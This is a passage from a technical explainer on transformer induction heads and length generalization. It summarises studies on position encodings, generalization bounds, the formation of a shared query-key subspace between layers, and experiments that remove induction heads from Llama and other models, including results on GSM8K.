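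The best position encoding depends on the task. Altabaa and colleagues found that only models without explicit position encodings handled the largest sizes on one bracket-matching task. In *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026), models without them also did best at distances beyond those in training. Training on a wider range of distances improved performance outside that range, but less than proportionally.

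Longer training sequences can be more useful than additional short ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study transformers with fixed numerical precision and no position encodings, a class that can represent induction heads. They prove that if two such models agree on every string up to a certain length $C$, they agree on all strings. The proof turns the comparison of the models into a machine that can never return to a state it has left, so any disagreement must appear within a limited number of state changes.

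For training on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ tokens, they bound the error on longer strings by

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a},\qquad a=\Pr\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(K,1/s)\ge C\big],$$

where $s$ is the number of token types and $B$ depends mainly on the sizes of the models. With two token types and $C=10$, $a$ is 0.001 for $K=10$ and 0.59 for $K=20$. Doubling the training length therefore reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 600. The bound covers idealised learners that fit the training data perfectly, so it doesn't establish that gradient descent finds a solution that works at every length.

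### A shared subspace between the layers

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, measured how two layers begin to work together during training. The training sequences had 64 tokens and contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice, with noise around it. Some token types were much more common than others. In the test sequences, all token types were equally likely and the repeated segment had 25 tokens.

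Both one-layer and two-layer models first learned to predict common tokens, which reduced the error only on the familiar distribution. Around step 2,000, the two-layer model abruptly became accurate on both distributions, but the one-layer model never did.

At the same moment, the two layers' weights became aligned. The first head's output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ writes mainly into a small set of directions in the residual stream, and the second head's query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ reads mainly from a small set. These subspaces were almost unrelated at first and then suddenly lined up. The product $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ also developed a strong diagonal, so it behaved roughly like a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix. For two token embeddings $x$ and $y$,

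$$x^\top W_{QK}W_{OV}\,y\approx\lambda\,x^\top y .$$

The second head therefore gives a high score to any pair of similar embeddings, however common the tokens are. This explains why the change in token frequencies did little harm. But the test used the same 64 token types as training, so it doesn't show that the circuit works with new tokens.

Variety in the training data mattered here too. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps. With a small pool, it memorised the segments instead.

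### Removing induction heads from language models

Song and colleagues also studied pretrained language models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. They removed the 50 heads that behaved most like induction heads and compared the effect with that of removing 50 random heads. On familiar prompts, such as sorting objects into the categories "sport", "plant" and "animal", removing the induction-like heads barely reduced accuracy. When arbitrary symbols replaced the category names, it reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did. The models probably relied on stored knowledge for the familiar labels but had to infer the symbols' meanings from the context.

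The contrast was less clear on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Song and colleagues made a second version of the problems by changing the numbers and replacing names and objects with symbols.

| Model and problems | All heads | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, original | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama2-70B, with symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
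| Llama3-70B, original | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama3-70B, with symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Removing induction heads hurt accuracy on both versions of the problems. Song and colleagues suggest that the models need these heads to copy intermediate results while writing out a solution. With only the top 100 removed, Llama3-70B did slightly better on the original problems and lost just one percentage point on those with symbols, so it apparently had many other heads that could do the same copying.

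They then tested whether language models use a shared subspace like the small transformer does. They estimated the subspace from the query-key matrices of the induction heads and edited a quarter of all heads. Preventing these heads from reading the subspace greatly reduced accuracy on copying, while restricting them to the subspace reduced it only mildly. The subspace had just 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and 5% of the residual stream's dimensions in the other models. Swapping query-key matrices among the induction heads also did little damage, but replacing them with matrices from random heads did a lot. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the simultaneous jumps in the small model.

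*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds concept induction heads that are separate from ordinary induction heads. They copy whole words made of several tokens, and their representations can be expressed in different languages. A model may therefore still have a way to copy from the context after its ordinary induction heads are removed.

In 2026, Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models on one-hop lookup, giving each a description of the task and three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, none passed the 90% threshold at an input size of 128. This may be because the task asks only for the latest match and uses a fixed alphabet, so longer inputs contain more earlier matches. An induction head that averages over all matches can then give the wrong answer even when it works as it should.
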